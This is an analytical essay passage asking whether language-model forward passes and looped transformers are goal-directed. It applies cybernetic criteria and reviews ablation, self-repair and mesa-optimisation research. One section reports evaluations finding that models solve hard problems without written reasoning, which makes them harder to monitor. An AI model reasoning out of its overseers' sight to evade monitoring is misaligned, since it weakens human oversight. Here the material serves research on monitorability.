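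Some criteria, such as integrated information, distinguish a loop from its unrolled version. Integrated information measures how far a system works as a whole rather than as separate parts. *The price of knowing how a network computes* describes a small looped network with integrated information of 0.28 bits and a chain with zero, although the two have identical input-output laws. The 1943 criterion cannot distinguish such a pair, so if the loop is purposive over T steps, its unrolled equivalent is too.

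Acyclicity does not establish feedback either. A program could run 200 copies of a network on the prompt alone and string their tokens together. That graph would also be acyclic, but no arrow would lead from one copy's token to another copy's input. The test for a return path is therefore whether a change made to an intermediate output alters later outputs. (Within one pass, a change to one layer also affects the layers above, which some researchers treat as steps of refinement, but a layer's vector is not an output of the network.)

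The observer has to make the change, and not just keep records, because records can fail to show how good control works. *A general framework for cyclic and fine-tuned causal models* (2021) describes a house with an ideal thermostat, where the indoor temperature stays constant whatever the weather and however much energy the heating uses. The records would show no connection between heating and indoor temperature, even though the heating keeps the temperature constant.

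### Replacing one token by hand

Suppose a prompt asks for three one-digit numbers that add up to 10, and the model replies 2, 3, 5. For simplicity, each number is one token and nothing separates them. An experimenter repeats the run, but after the second step replaces the 3 with a 4 and lets the program continue. The amount still needed to reach 10 is now 4 instead of 5.

| Third token after the replacement | Sum | What it suggests |
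|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | No sign that the replacement had any effect |
| 4 | 10 | The replacement affected the third step, and the change removes the deviation |
| 6 | 12 | The replacement affected the third step, and the change adds to the deviation |

Either a 4 or a 6 would point to a return path, but only the 4 fits negative feedback. The experimenter also has to allow for chance, because a random draw might have produced a different third token without any replacement. Suppose these are the network's probabilities:

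| Prefix after the prompt | Probability of 4 | Probability of 5 | Probability of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 2, 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The program lays the three probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, draws a random number and picks the token whose stretch contains it. With the order 4, 5, 6 and a draw of 0.3, the replacement changes the third token from 5 to 4. A draw of 0.85 gives 5 in both runs, although the probabilities have changed a great deal. With the order 6, 5, 4, the same draw gives 5 before the replacement and 4 after it. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* that samplers with identical probabilities can differ in which token would have followed. Comparing the two lists of probabilities is safer because they do not depend on the draw.

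A replacement may also have no visible effect at the next step but a large one later. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an answer about the British head of state, in which the monarch named at the end can depend on whether the model wrote 2021 or 2024 as the current year. The experimenter should therefore check the whole time span before concluding that there is no return path.

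The experiment gives the same probabilities at the third step whether the object is the network or the sampler. The choice determines whether the replaced token counts as a disturbance in the network's surroundings or a change inside the sampler. The experiment cannot be run on a single forward pass, which has no earlier output to replace.

### Stating a verdict

| Object | Time span | What returns to the object |
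|---|---|---|
| The network | One forward pass | Nothing |
| The network | One reply | Its chosen tokens, through the text outside it |
| The sampler | One reply | Nothing from outside; the tokens circulate within it |
| The sampler | A conversation | The user's responses to what it has written |
| The network and its training program | Training | The measured error, which changes the weights |

The goal matters as much as the object and the time span. In the example, a third token of 4 restores the sum to 10. If the goal had been three different numbers, the same token would have spoiled the reply, since 2, 4, 4 contains a repetition and 2, 4, 5 does not. So a verdict should specify all three. An experimenter can test the claim "Over a three-token reply, this network corrects deviations from a sum of 10", but "Language models are purposive" omits the time span and the goal and identifies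 the object only vaguely.

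## Judging a single forward pass

Suppose a prompt asks for three one-digit numbers that add up to 10, and the model has already written 2 and 3. The next pass produces the probabilities for the third number. Before it runs, a judge can set the goal state, which is that nearly all the probability goes to 5.

| Condition | One pass on the prefix ending "2, 3" | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The running network, with its hardware and power supply | Yes |
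| Output | The probabilities for the next token | Yes |
| Goal state | Nearly all the probability on 5 | Yes |
| Error signal | The prefix shows how much is missing from the sum, but no signal shows how far the network's own probabilities are from the goal state | Only before the pass |
| Change during the act | A different error in the output cannot produce a different pass | No |
| Reduction of the error | There is no correction to assess | No |

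A forward pass computes its probabilities from the prefix alone, and the prefix doesn't change during the pass. If the network wrongly favors 6 over 5, giving them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, that error exists only after the pass has ended and has no path back to the layers that caused it. A single forward pass is therefore never teleological in the strict sense, even when its answers are good.

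### The frog's strike and the middle reading

A forward pass resembles the frog's strike at a fly. The prefix directs the pass as the fly's position directs the strike, but neither can adjust to later changes. If someone edits the prefix from "2, 3" to "2, 4" while a pass is running on a copy of it, the pass still gives 5 the highest probability, just as the strike lands where the fly was even if the fly has moved.

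The frog's strike and the forward pass both run without feedback, but for different reasons. According to Rosenblueth and colleagues, the strike is too fast for feedback to correct it, so a slower one might allow correction. Slowing down a forward pass would not, because the network has no connection that could carry information about the output back to its layers.

The middle reading is less strict because it accepts a signal that arrives only before the act. A pass can satisfy it if the prefix carries information about the goal and the output varies with that information. A judge can test this by running passes on different prefixes. If the network gives the highest probability to 5 after "2, 3", 4 after "2, 4" and 2 after "7, 1", then the amount needed to reach 10 directs its output. If 5 is the most probable output every time, the prefix only triggers the pass and doesn't direct its output.

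Some prompts carry no such information. If a user asks a model to guess the number written on a hidden card, nothing in the prompt depends on the card, so a correct guess is luck. Factual questions are a mixed case. The prefix "The capital of France is" identifies the question, and the weights supply the answer. If France moved its capital to Lyon tomorrow, the prompt and the weights would stay the same, and the pass would still favour "Paris". The pass is aimed at the facts as training recorded them, which can be out of date.

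### Correction between layers

A more serious challenge to the strict verdict comes from inside the pass. Each layer adds something to the running total in the residual stream, so perhaps each one corrects the total it receives from the layer below. Suppose that the total is a single number x, that its proper value is b, and that every layer closes half the gap:

x(l+1) = x(l) + 0.5·(b − x(l))

This is the autopilot's rule with a gain of 0.5 and layers instead of minutes. The table shows how x changes, starting from 0, when b is 10 and when the network misreads b as 9.

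| Layers completed | x, with b read as 10 | Internal error | x, with b read as 9 | Internal error | Distance from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 6.75 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 1.25 | 7.875 | 1.125 | 2.125 |
| 4 | 9.375 | 0.625 | 8.4375 | 0.5625 | 1.5625 |

Like the thermostat's history, these layers form a one-way graph but still correct errors. If something adds 4 to x after the second layer, raising it from 7.5 to 11.5, the next two layers move it back toward b, to 10.75 and then 10.375. An observer who treats the layers as the object and the residual stream as the surroundings they act on will find negative feedback with x = b as the goal state.

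That finding is limited. When the network misreads b as 9 instead of 10, the internal error after four layers is slightly smaller than it would have been with the right value, although x is further from 10. With more layers, x would settle near 9, and no signal would indicate the mistake. Since attention reaches the prompt's positions at every layer, a higher layer might read the prompt again and replace the 9 with a 10, but only if the prompt contains evidence that b is 10.

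A thermostat can be wrong in the same way. If its thermometer reads one degree too high, it holds the room at 19 degrees instead of 20 and never detects the difference. The thermostat still differs from the network because it measures the room, which its own heating has warmed, so it responds if someone opens a window. The layers measure only x, and nothing that happens to the probabilities after they leave the network can affect the pass that produced them. The layers can therefore bring x closer to b without the network correcting its answer.

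### What happens when researchers damage a layer

Real transformers may not contain a rule this simple. Researchers look for correction between layers by *ablating* part of a network and seeing how the rest responds. They replace the part's output with zeros or with its output on a different text.

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind disabled parts of a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played professionally, and measured how much every later layer added to the logit of the token that the intact model favoured. When they disabled the attention part of layer 18, for example, the attention part of layer 20 contributed more. Late feed-forward parts, which normally lower the favoured token's logit, lowered it less. For ablations at middle layers, the two responses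 together restored about 70% of the drop in the logit.

McGrath and colleagues describe the late feed-forward parts as having a "negative-feedback/erasure effect". "Negative feedback" is a loose fit, since the output of these parts never returns to the attention layers they oppose. Erasure also makes the restored share look larger than it is. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which an early part adds x to a logit and a later part responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the early part also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. The usual measure counts the other 0.7x as repaired, even though the two parts together had contributed only 0.3x and all of that is lost. The growth in layer 20's attention is better evidence of correction, because there a later part adds something that was missing.

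Rushing and Nanda studied individual *attention heads*, which work side by side within a layer, and used a much wider range of text, with one test covering a million tokens. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it overshot, and removing a head that had supported the correct token raised that token's logit.

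Part of the effect turned out to be a side effect of arithmetic. Before computing the logits, the network divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the network divides by less and everything that remains grows. If S is the factor before the ablation and S′ the factor after it, the change in the logit is

(S/S′ − 1)·(old logit) + (S/S′)·(change in the head's direct contribution)

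If a logit is 10, a head contributed 0.5, and the ratio is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51, or −0.31, so nearly two fifths of the damage disappears without any later layer responding to it. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism might explain 30% of self-repair, and they warn that much of the rest could also be a by-product of putting the network into states that never occur in use. However, *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) finds that compensation in a vision model depends on what the removed block computed, not just on the size of the disturbance.

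Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked whether later parts switch on when an earlier part fails. They gave four models statements to judge as true or false, and in each model they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the verdict. They then changed the signal in these neurons by degrees, from its normal value (a dose λ of +1), through neutral (0), to the value for the opposite verdict (−1). A backup that waited for a failure would do nothing new until the dose fell far enough. Most of the later units instead followed a straight line:

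E(λ) = own + γ·λ

Here E is the unit's contribution to the verdict, and own and γ are constants. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and in 52 of those the slope was negative, meaning the unit opposed the signal. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that these units are counterweights, which oppose the signal all the time, and that an ablation removes this opposition.

This rules out an emergency response but not control. The autopilot's correction, k·(r − y), is also a straight line with a negative slope, and its gain is also set before any gust arrives. The point where the line crosses zero is a better clue. An autopilot makes no correction when the ship is on course, but in the undamaged Gemma model, one counterweight lowered the verdict score by 2.1. It began to support the verdict only after the researchers had weakened or reversed the signal. If such a unit regulates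 anything, it regulates towards a verdict weaker than the model's normal one.

Repair also weakens as models grow, at least in one much-studied task. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Certain heads retrieve the right name. The researchers removed enough of these heads to reduce support for "Mary" over "John" by 0.5 logits, and compared models from the Pythia family, which were all trained on the same data in the same order.

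| Logits in favour of the right name | 410 million parameters | 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Support removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Support restored by the rest of the network | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Loss remaining at the output | −0.05 | 0.38 |
| Suppression of the right name before the damage | 1.1 | 0.2 |

The small model overcorrects slightly, while most of the damage remains in the large one. The last row suggests why. In the smaller models, the middle layers favour "Mary" too strongly and later heads reduce that preference, so damage to the retrieving heads leaves less for the later heads to suppress. In the two largest models, the preference is strongest at the output, with little excess to remove. Gupta and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis. If it is right, the small models follow the layer-by-layer rule in the example more closely than the larger ones do.

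Rushing and Nanda discuss what they call the Iterative Inference hypothesis, which would make self-repair unsurprising. It holds that each layer treats its input as a guess at the final output and tries to reduce the error between that guess and the true next token. As stated, this cannot be quite right, because the true next token is not available during the pass. A layer can at most reduce the distance between the guess and what the network has inferred so far, which corresponds to b as read, not to b.

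Rushing and Nanda's most interesting evidence is a head in GPT-2 Medium that they call self-repressing. When they tripled the head's output, added this to the stream that the head reads, and ran the head again, it contributed less. A part would behave this way if it checked whether its job was already done. But they had to build the return path themselves, since in an ordinary pass a head never receives its own output. They also report evidence against the hypothesis. For instance, heads that continue repeated patterns do not seem to undergo repair at all.

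### Gradient descent inside a pass

There is one kind of task in which the error signal can be written down exactly. A prompt may contain a few worked examples, from which the model picks up the rule without any change to its weights. Say the examples pair 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, and the question is what goes with 3. If the rule has the form y = w·x, a learner can start with w = 0 and improve it by *gradient descent*, the method that also trains neural networks:

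new w = w + η·(sum over the examples of (y − w·x)·x)

The term y − w·x is the error on one example, and η sets the size of the step. With η = 0.1, the first step gives w = 1, the second 1.5 and the third 1.75. The answers for the input 3 are 3, 4.5 and 5.25, which approach 6. The gap to 6 halves each time, as the gap did for x.

*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), by Johannes von Oswald and colleagues, shows that a single attention layer without the softmax can carry out such a step. The layer adds up the y values, weighting each by how well its x matches the x in question. Here that gives 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3, the same as the first step. The paper proposes that transformers trained on suitable tasks learn to do this on their own, and reports finding the construction in trained networks. A sequel, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023),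 hypothesizes that the network keeps revising an internal model in this way as tokens arrive.

This may not extend far beyond simple cases. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that, under a certain condition on the data, training produces a transformer that takes one step of gradient descent on a least-squares problem. It also proves that in general the trained transformer will not perform plain gradient descent on that problem.

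Where the account does hold, the prompt supplies the reference and the layers reduce a real error, but this is the error on the examples rather than on the answer. Suppose the prompt wrongly pairs 2 with 5. The value of w that best fits the two examples is then 2.4, so the more the layers reduced their error, the closer they would come to 7.2, which is wrong.

### Looped and recurrent-depth models

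In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own weights and runs once per pass on a given position. A looped or *recurrent-depth* transformer applies one block of layers to its hidden state repeatedly before it produces a token. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, distinguishes this loop from ordinary autoregressive sampling. Both are feedback in the engineer's loose sense, but the loop updates a hidden state, while sampling updates a text, so they are stable under different conditions.

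The rule for x describes such a block well. If the block repeats until a round changes x by less than 0.1, then with b = 10 it stops after seven rounds when x starts at 0, reaching about 9.92, and after four when x starts at 9. The number of rounds now depends on the initial error, and in each round after the first, the block receives its own previous output. If a judge treats the block as the object and the hidden state as its surroundings, nothing on the strict checklist rules the block out. Gradient descent fits this design well because each round could take one more step, a possibility that *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (2024) examines.

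The contrast with a one-way pass is less clear here, but it still exists. Seven rounds of the block are equivalent to seven ordinary layers with identical weights, so the judgment of the network as a whole is the same in both cases. The network outputs its probabilities at the end, and none of their effects can return to it before it finishes. If a looped network misread b, it would still stop near 9, and its small last change would look like success.

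### Can one pass pursue a goal?

Writers on AI risk have debated the related question of whether a feedforward network can be an optimiser. Doubters point out that search usually needs a loop in which a program proposes an option, evaluates it, keeps the better one and tries again. A network that runs once from input to output seems to have no room for such a loop. They think a trained network can follow rules of thumb that look goal-directed without searching for anything.

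*Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"* records an online discussion between two forum users, habryka and dxu. dxu starts from the idea that a system needs a representation of a goal when it is easier to describe the desired outcome than to list acceptable ways of reaching it. Fixed rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, but in more complicated settings reasoning from outcomes replaces these rules. habryka could imagine a model searching over the course of a full reply but had trouble imagining it doing so within one pass, because most search is recurrent.

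AlphaZero is DeepMind's program for chess and similar games. In one pass, its network outputs only probabilities for the next move and an estimate of how the game will end. But it was trained to imitate the results of a search through 800 positions, so its layers presumably do something that amounts to looking ahead. A language model that imitates people who plan could do the same. A pass takes a fixed amount of time, which limits the depth of any search, but a large enough network might still do some searching.

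By the end, the disagreement is mostly about training. In pretraining, a model predicts each token from text that somebody else wrote, so training doesn't reward it for choosing a token that would make its own later tokens easier to predict. habryka's example is a model that would benefit from restating a long problem before it drops out of view. The model never learns to do this unless people do it in the training text. habryka therefore calls such models "1-token" reasoners, although a forward pass may well represent words that come later. One commenter replied that sampling token by token from the model's probabilities is equivalent to sampling whole texts from the distribution it has learned. That is correct, but as habryka answered, it describes the distribution of texts the model produces, not what training rewards. habryka also accepted that reinforcement learning on whole replies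 optimises many tokens together.

The cybernetic verdict holds whichever side is right. Suppose a pass internally tries 4, 5 and 6 as the third number, finds that they give sums of 9, 10 and 11, and puts its probability on 5. That is optimisation by any ordinary standard, and it makes the pass a good candidate for the broad and middle readings. But if the network had added 2 and 3 to make 6, the same search would have chosen 4, and the pass would have ended with no sign of the error. A thermostat, by contrast, corrects its errors without doing any search.

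### Hard problems without written working

The strict criterion does not measure ability. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a report on its tests of frontier models. One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any steps. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), by the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before it was about 6 minutes.

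An answer given without written reasoning can still take several forward passes, one for each token. But the model cannot store intermediate results in the text for later use, so most of the computation has to happen between the bottom layer and the top. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes the ability to reason without written steps partly to pretraining, since models that predict text better are also better at this. Some architectural changes also help.

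A forward pass can be right at the first attempt, even though the number of layers limits how many operations it can perform in sequence and it cannot recover if it goes wrong. A frog eats well on strikes that it cannot correct. Engineers often use feedforward compensation, in which a system senses a disturbance in advance and cancels it without measuring the result.

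## Looser criteria that a one-way computation can meet

From the 1940s to the 1960s, several philosophers tried to define goal-directedness as a pattern of behaviour in which a system reaches the same state from many starting points or despite interference. They wanted one definition to cover both a falcon chasing its prey and a heat-seeking missile, as Tugby explains in *The property of goal-directedness* (2024), and they wanted to avoid words such as "purpose" and "intention". Their basic definitions don't require a path from output back to input, so a single forward pass may satisfy them even though it can never satisfy the strict reading.

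Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of France in four separate prompts: one plain, one in Spanish, one with two spelling mistakes, and one long-winded. Each time, one forward pass puts nearly all the probability on "Paris".

### Plasticity

The philosopher of science R. B. Braithwaite based his account, published in 1953, on *plasticity*. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it can reach that outcome by different causal paths or from different initial positions. For Braithwaite, as Tugby notes in *Teleology*, different initial positions meant different environmental conditions, not just different places in one environment. If F is the set of conditions under consideration and G is the goal state, the definition turns on the set

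V = { f in F : starting from f, the behaviour ends in G }

Braithwaite called V the variancy. Behaviour is plastic if V has more than one member, and the more varied its members, the more plastic the behaviour. If a falcon can reach its prey from anywhere in a field, its hunting is highly plastic.

The forward pass is also plastic when four phrasings all lead to "Paris", but so is a faulty network that answers "Paris" to every prompt. A judge could tell the two apart by adding four prompts about the capital of Japan, which the working network answers with "Tokyo". The result then depends on which goal state the judge has in mind.

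| Goal state | Prompts from which the working network reaches it | Prompts from which the stuck network reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| The capital of the country named in the prompt | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The stuck network is the more plastic of the two if the goal state is "Paris". It does worse if the goal state is the correct capital, but it still succeeds from four starting conditions, and the definition requires only two. Plasticity alone is therefore too loose a criterion, because it counts the starting conditions from which a system succeeds, whether or not the system had to do anything different in each of them.

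### Directive correlation

Gerd Sommerhoff's account of 1950 fills that gap. It requires the system's response to vary with whatever threatens the goal, so that the two together still produce the right outcome. He called this *directive correlation*. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, restate it with five sets and illustrate them with a hunter shooting at a pheasant:

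- Z contains all the possible outcomes, hits and misses alike.
- G contains the good outcomes, in which the shot hits the bird.
- D contains the disturbances, such as the angle of the bird's flight, the wind and the hunter's posture at that moment. Sommerhoff's name for D was the coenetic variable.
- S contains events in the bird and the gun.
- R contains events in the regulator, which here is the hunter's brain.

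A disturbance d produces an event φ(d) in S and a response ρ(d) in R, and ψ combines the two into an outcome. Regulation succeeds if

ψ(ρ(d), φ(d)) is in G, for every d in D

Suppose slow, medium and fast birds require the hunter to aim 1, 2 and 3 metres ahead. A hunter who gives each bird the right lead satisfies the condition, but one who always aims 2 metres ahead does not, because that hits only the medium birds. Someone who saw both hunters shoot at a medium bird could not tell which of them satisfied the condition, because it also covers birds that might have flown past and didn't. Tugby therefore classes Sommerhoff's definition as counterfactual.

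For the network, let D be the country named in the prompt, S its capital, and R the network's output. The outcome is good if R matches S. The working network satisfies the condition for France and Japan, while the stuck network resembles the hunter who always aims 2 metres ahead.

Phrasing is a less obvious disturbance, because a member of D must tend to drive the outcome out of G. A change of wording cannot change the stuck network's answer of "Paris". In the working network, the Spanish question and the misspelt one enter the bottom layer as quite different vectors, and the layers have to process them differently to reach the same answer. Phrasing is therefore a disturbance in the working network, and the network compensates for it.

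Conant and Ashby go on to measure success in another way, by the entropy of the outcomes,

H(Z) = −(sum over outcomes z of p(z)·log₂ p(z))

which is lowest when the outcome is always the same. This measure ignores G. If the outcomes are "right" and "wrong", a network that is right nine times in ten scores 0.47 bits, and one that is wrong every time scores a perfect 0. The two men acknowledge that a mathematician could devise cases in which their measures of success diverge.

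Conant and Ashby use entropy to prove that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Among the regulators that minimise the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z), the simplest gives one fixed response to each state of the system. In the theorem, "model" means only this mapping from the system's states, S, to the regulator's responses, R. In *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025) apply the theorem to AI and propose viewing intelligence as good regulation without purpose. They argue that much behaviour only looks purposeful, as when a deep learning model learns a pattern that is not its target. They don't offer a test for distinguishing purposeful behaviour from behaviour that only looks purposeful, but the proof is at least consistent with their view, because none of its premises involves a purpose.

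### Sensing the cause or sensing the error

In a hunter's shot, information about the bird reaches the brain before the trigger moves. W. Ross Ashby, the British cybernetician who wrote the 1970 paper with Roger Conant, had already compared this arrangement with feedback in his 1956 textbook, *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. A mouse that runs for its hole when a cat approaches reacts before the claws strike. A water bath's thermostat cannot react in advance, because it receives no information about a cold flask until the water temperature starts to fall. Ashby called the thermostat's kind of regulator *error-controlled* in the textbook, and he and Conant called the mouse's kind of regulation *cause-controlled* in the 1970 paper.

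Suppose a room should stay at 20 degrees. Without extra heating, a cold front would cool it by 10 degrees and an open window by 3. A cause-controlled heater has a thermometer outdoors. When the weather would cool the room by d degrees, the heater adds g·d degrees of warmth, where g is its gain, so the room ends up (1 − g)·d degrees too cold. The outdoor thermometer does not register the open window. An error-controlled heater has its thermometer indoors and, every ten minutes, adds enough warmth to make up half the remaining shortfall. For simplicity, suppose the room responds to heating at once.

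| Disturbance | Shortfall with outdoor sensor, g = 1 | Shortfall with outdoor sensor, g = 0.9 | Shortfall with indoor sensor, every ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold front, 10 degrees | 0 | 1 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25, 0.625 |
| Open window, 3 degrees | 3 | 3 | 3, 1.5, 0.75, 0.375, 0.1875 |

With a gain of exactly 1, heating controlled by the outdoor sensor cancels the effect of the cold front before anyone in the room feels it. With a gain of 0.9, the room stays 1 degree too cold for as long as the cold front lasts, because nothing measures the room temperature to detect the error. Neither gain reduces the 3-degree drop caused by the window. Heating controlled by the indoor sensor removes most of the effect of both disturbances without any information about their causes, and would also remove most of the 1-degree error left by the outdoor sensor, but it cannot act until the room is already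 cold.

Ashby argued that an error-controlled regulator can never be perfect, because it gets its information from its own errors. If a thermostat held a room at exactly 20 degrees, the indoor thermometer would show no effect of the weather, and the heater would have nothing to respond to. In practice this matters little when small errors do little harm, because the regulator uses them to prevent large ones.

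Conant and Ashby called error control "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method of regulation". They give the example of a cow. If its blood temperature falls, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But when experimenters drive ice-cold air past the cow, its blood temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already signalled the cold. The reflex triggered by a fall in blood temperature is only a reserve.

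This reverses the 1943 ranking, in which Rosenblueth and his co-authors treated behaviour with feedback as more effective. Conant and Ashby's claim holds only where the regulator can sense every disturbance that matters and respond with the right gain. The cow evidently cannot, since it needs a reserve. With both an outdoor sensor at a gain of 0.9 and an indoor sensor, the cold front and the window together would leave a shortfall of 4 degrees at first and 0.25 degrees after four corrections.

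A forward pass is a cause-controlled regulator. The prompt gives the network the country and the wording, the weights determine the response, and the pass gets no feedback on whether the answer was right. It fails in the same two ways as the outdoor sensor. If the weights handle a certain misspelling badly, so that "Paris" gets a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.99, the same error will occur every time someone sends that prompt. Some disturbances also occur where the pass cannot detect them. After a pass gives "Paris" a probability of 0.98, the sampling program's random draw will still pick another token about one time in fifty, and only a later pass could respond to that.

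### Persistence

Ernest Nagel's 1961 account adds *persistence*. If something blocks a persistent system's route to the goal while the behaviour is under way, the system takes another route. Nagel considers a system with parts A, B and C, whose states can change, and a goal state G that is distinctive of the system and not accidental. A *primary variation* is a change in one part that would take the system out of G if the other parts stayed as they were. The system is "directively organized" if the other parts then change so that it stays in G or returns towards it.

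For instance, let G be the condition that the states A, B and C add up to 10, and let them start at 2, 3 and 5. If A rises from 2 to 4, the sum becomes 12, so the change is a primary variation. The system compensates if B and C together fall by 2. Nagel allowed for degrees, so a system that can compensate only when A stays below 5 is less directively organized than one that can compensate for any value up to 10.

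Rewording the prompt tests for plasticity rather than persistence, because each wording starts a separate forward pass. Nagel's account also covers changes in the environment, but a test of persistence has to interfere with a pass that has already begun, and editing the prompt no longer affects that pass.

In the ablation experiments described earlier, however, when researchers disabled part of a network, later parts partly compensated. If "Paris" would otherwise have lost its lead, this is a primary variation followed by compensation, and it needs no return path because the compensating parts come after the damage. A pass can therefore be persistent towards its answer, but only when later parts can respond to the damage, so it can't compensate for a fault in the last step. Because the compensation was also incomplete, a forward pass has a low degree of goal-directedness at best on Nagel's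 account.

### The ball in the bowl

Plasticity and persistence have well-known counterexamples. A ball at the bottom of a bowl rolls back there whichever way someone pushes it. A pendulum disturbed by wind eventually comes to rest at its lowest point again. Each reaches the same state from many starting positions and returns to it after a disturbance, yet few people would say that the ball has the goal of reaching the bottom.

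One reply accepts that the ball in the bowl is goal-directed. If goal-directedness comes in degrees, as Nagel and Braithwaite held, the ball may have a little of it and a homing missile much more, because the missile copes with a wide range of changes, while a ball lifted out of the bowl won't find its way back. Tugby wonders why the cybernetic theorists did not say this, and cites recent work by Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock that develops the idea of degrees. The drawback of this reply is that it makes almost any stable object slightly goal-directed, and a forward pass would then almost certainly qualify.

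Nagel preferred to add a condition, with roots in Sommerhoff's work, that the states of the parts must be *independent*. No law of nature may fix the state of one part, at a given moment, from the state of another. For a pendulum of mass m at an angle θ from the vertical, gravity pulls back along the arc with a force of

F = −m·g·sin θ

where g is now the acceleration due to gravity. Anyone who holds the pendulum at 10 degrees has thereby fixed the restoring force as well. Nagel contrasts this with the Watt governor, whose spinning arms rise as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce its steam supply. If an engineer disconnects the governor from the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any position of the arms. What relates the two is the way someone built the machine.

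The outdoor sensor passes this test because, if the wire to the heater is cut, any weather can occur with any heater setting. A network also passes, since with different weights the prompt about France could lead to "Tokyo" as easily as to "Paris". The independence criterion therefore excludes the ball but not one-way computation.

Others, including Frederick Adams in 1979, required goal-directed systems to contain a negative-feedback mechanism. This excludes the ball, the pendulum and the forward pass. Tugby regards the feedback and independence requirements as complementary, with feedback as one mechanism that makes Nagel's condition true, and leaves open whether there are others. The outdoor sensor suggests that there are, so whether a forward pass counts as goal-directed depends on which of the two requirements is used.

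The table applies each account to the same four systems. For the networks, the goal state is the capital of the country named in the prompt.

| Criterion | Ball in a bowl | Network stuck on "Paris" | Working forward pass | Room thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plasticity | Yes | Yes, for prompts about France | Yes | Yes |
| Directive correlation, without independence | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, within a tolerance |
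| Persistence, with independence | No | No | Only after some kinds of damage | Yes |
| Negative feedback | No | No | No | Yes |

The ball and the forward pass each lack something the other has. If someone pushes the ball again on its way back, it still ends up at the bottom, so it recovers from errors in its position. A forward pass cannot recover from errors in its answer, but a network can learn almost any relation between prompts and answers, whereas the ball could not have behaved otherwise under the same laws.

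### Several goals for one behaviour

Even a system that meets these conditions may not have the goal an observer has picked. In Israel Scheffler's 1963 example, a cat crouches at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. Its behaviour fits the goal of catching a mouse, but also other goals, such as catching a bird. A forward pass that outputs "Paris" likewise fits the goal of giving the true answer, and presumably also the goal of giving the word that most often followed such questions in the training text. Rewording the question about France cannot separate these two goals, but a question to which most people give the same wrong answer might.

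The usual remedy is to ask what the system would have done in other circumstances, such as whether a cat waiting for a mouse would have pounced if one had appeared. A network is far easier to study this way than a cat, because an experimenter can run the same weights on any number of prompts, and no run affects the next. But Tugby points out that such tests can mislead. If the cat's owner brings some salmon just as the mouse appears, the cat may turn to that instead. The prediction that it would pounce was then false, even though the cat had been waiting for a mouse.

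A prompt can act like the salmon. If the prompt is a question about the capital of France followed by "give a wrong answer", the network may put most of its probability on "Lyon". One judge could say that the instruction blocked the goal of answering correctly, and another that the goal was to follow the prompt and the network achieved it. Adding "unless an obstacle intervenes" to the test does not settle which judge is right. Nobody can list every possible obstacle, and if an obstacle is whatever stops the system from reaching its goal, the judge has to know the goal before applying the test.

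A pocket calculator is a harder case for these definitions than the ball. It shows 5 for both 2 + 3 and 1 + 4, and 9 for 4 + 5, so it is plastic with respect to the correct sum, and its output varies with the keys as directive correlation requires. It also satisfies independence, because a different circuit would show different sums. By these standards, every device that reliably computes the right function is goal-directed, so they are too loose a test of whether a device has a goal. Meeting them does show that a device's output fits the task across a range of cases and not just in one, which is not true of the stuck network.

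Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, offer a way to keep both parts of that conclusion. They distinguish being goal-directed, which is a kind of behaviour, from having a goal, which is one possible explanation of that behaviour, and argue that writers on the subject often confuse the two. They identify goal-directed behaviour by whether it can be mistaken. Such behaviour can happen too late, too weakly or on the wrong occasion.

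One of their examples works much as a forward pass does. Blood must clot after an injury, but platelets, the cells that start a clot, cannot detect injuries. They respond to a short sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that an injury to a blood vessel reliably exposes. Hill and colleagues call such a sequence a marker. Because platelets respond to the marker rather than the injury, a clot can also form where there is no wound and block an artery. Similarly, a network responds to words in a prompt rather than to France, and its output will be wrong when the words poorly indicate what the user needs.

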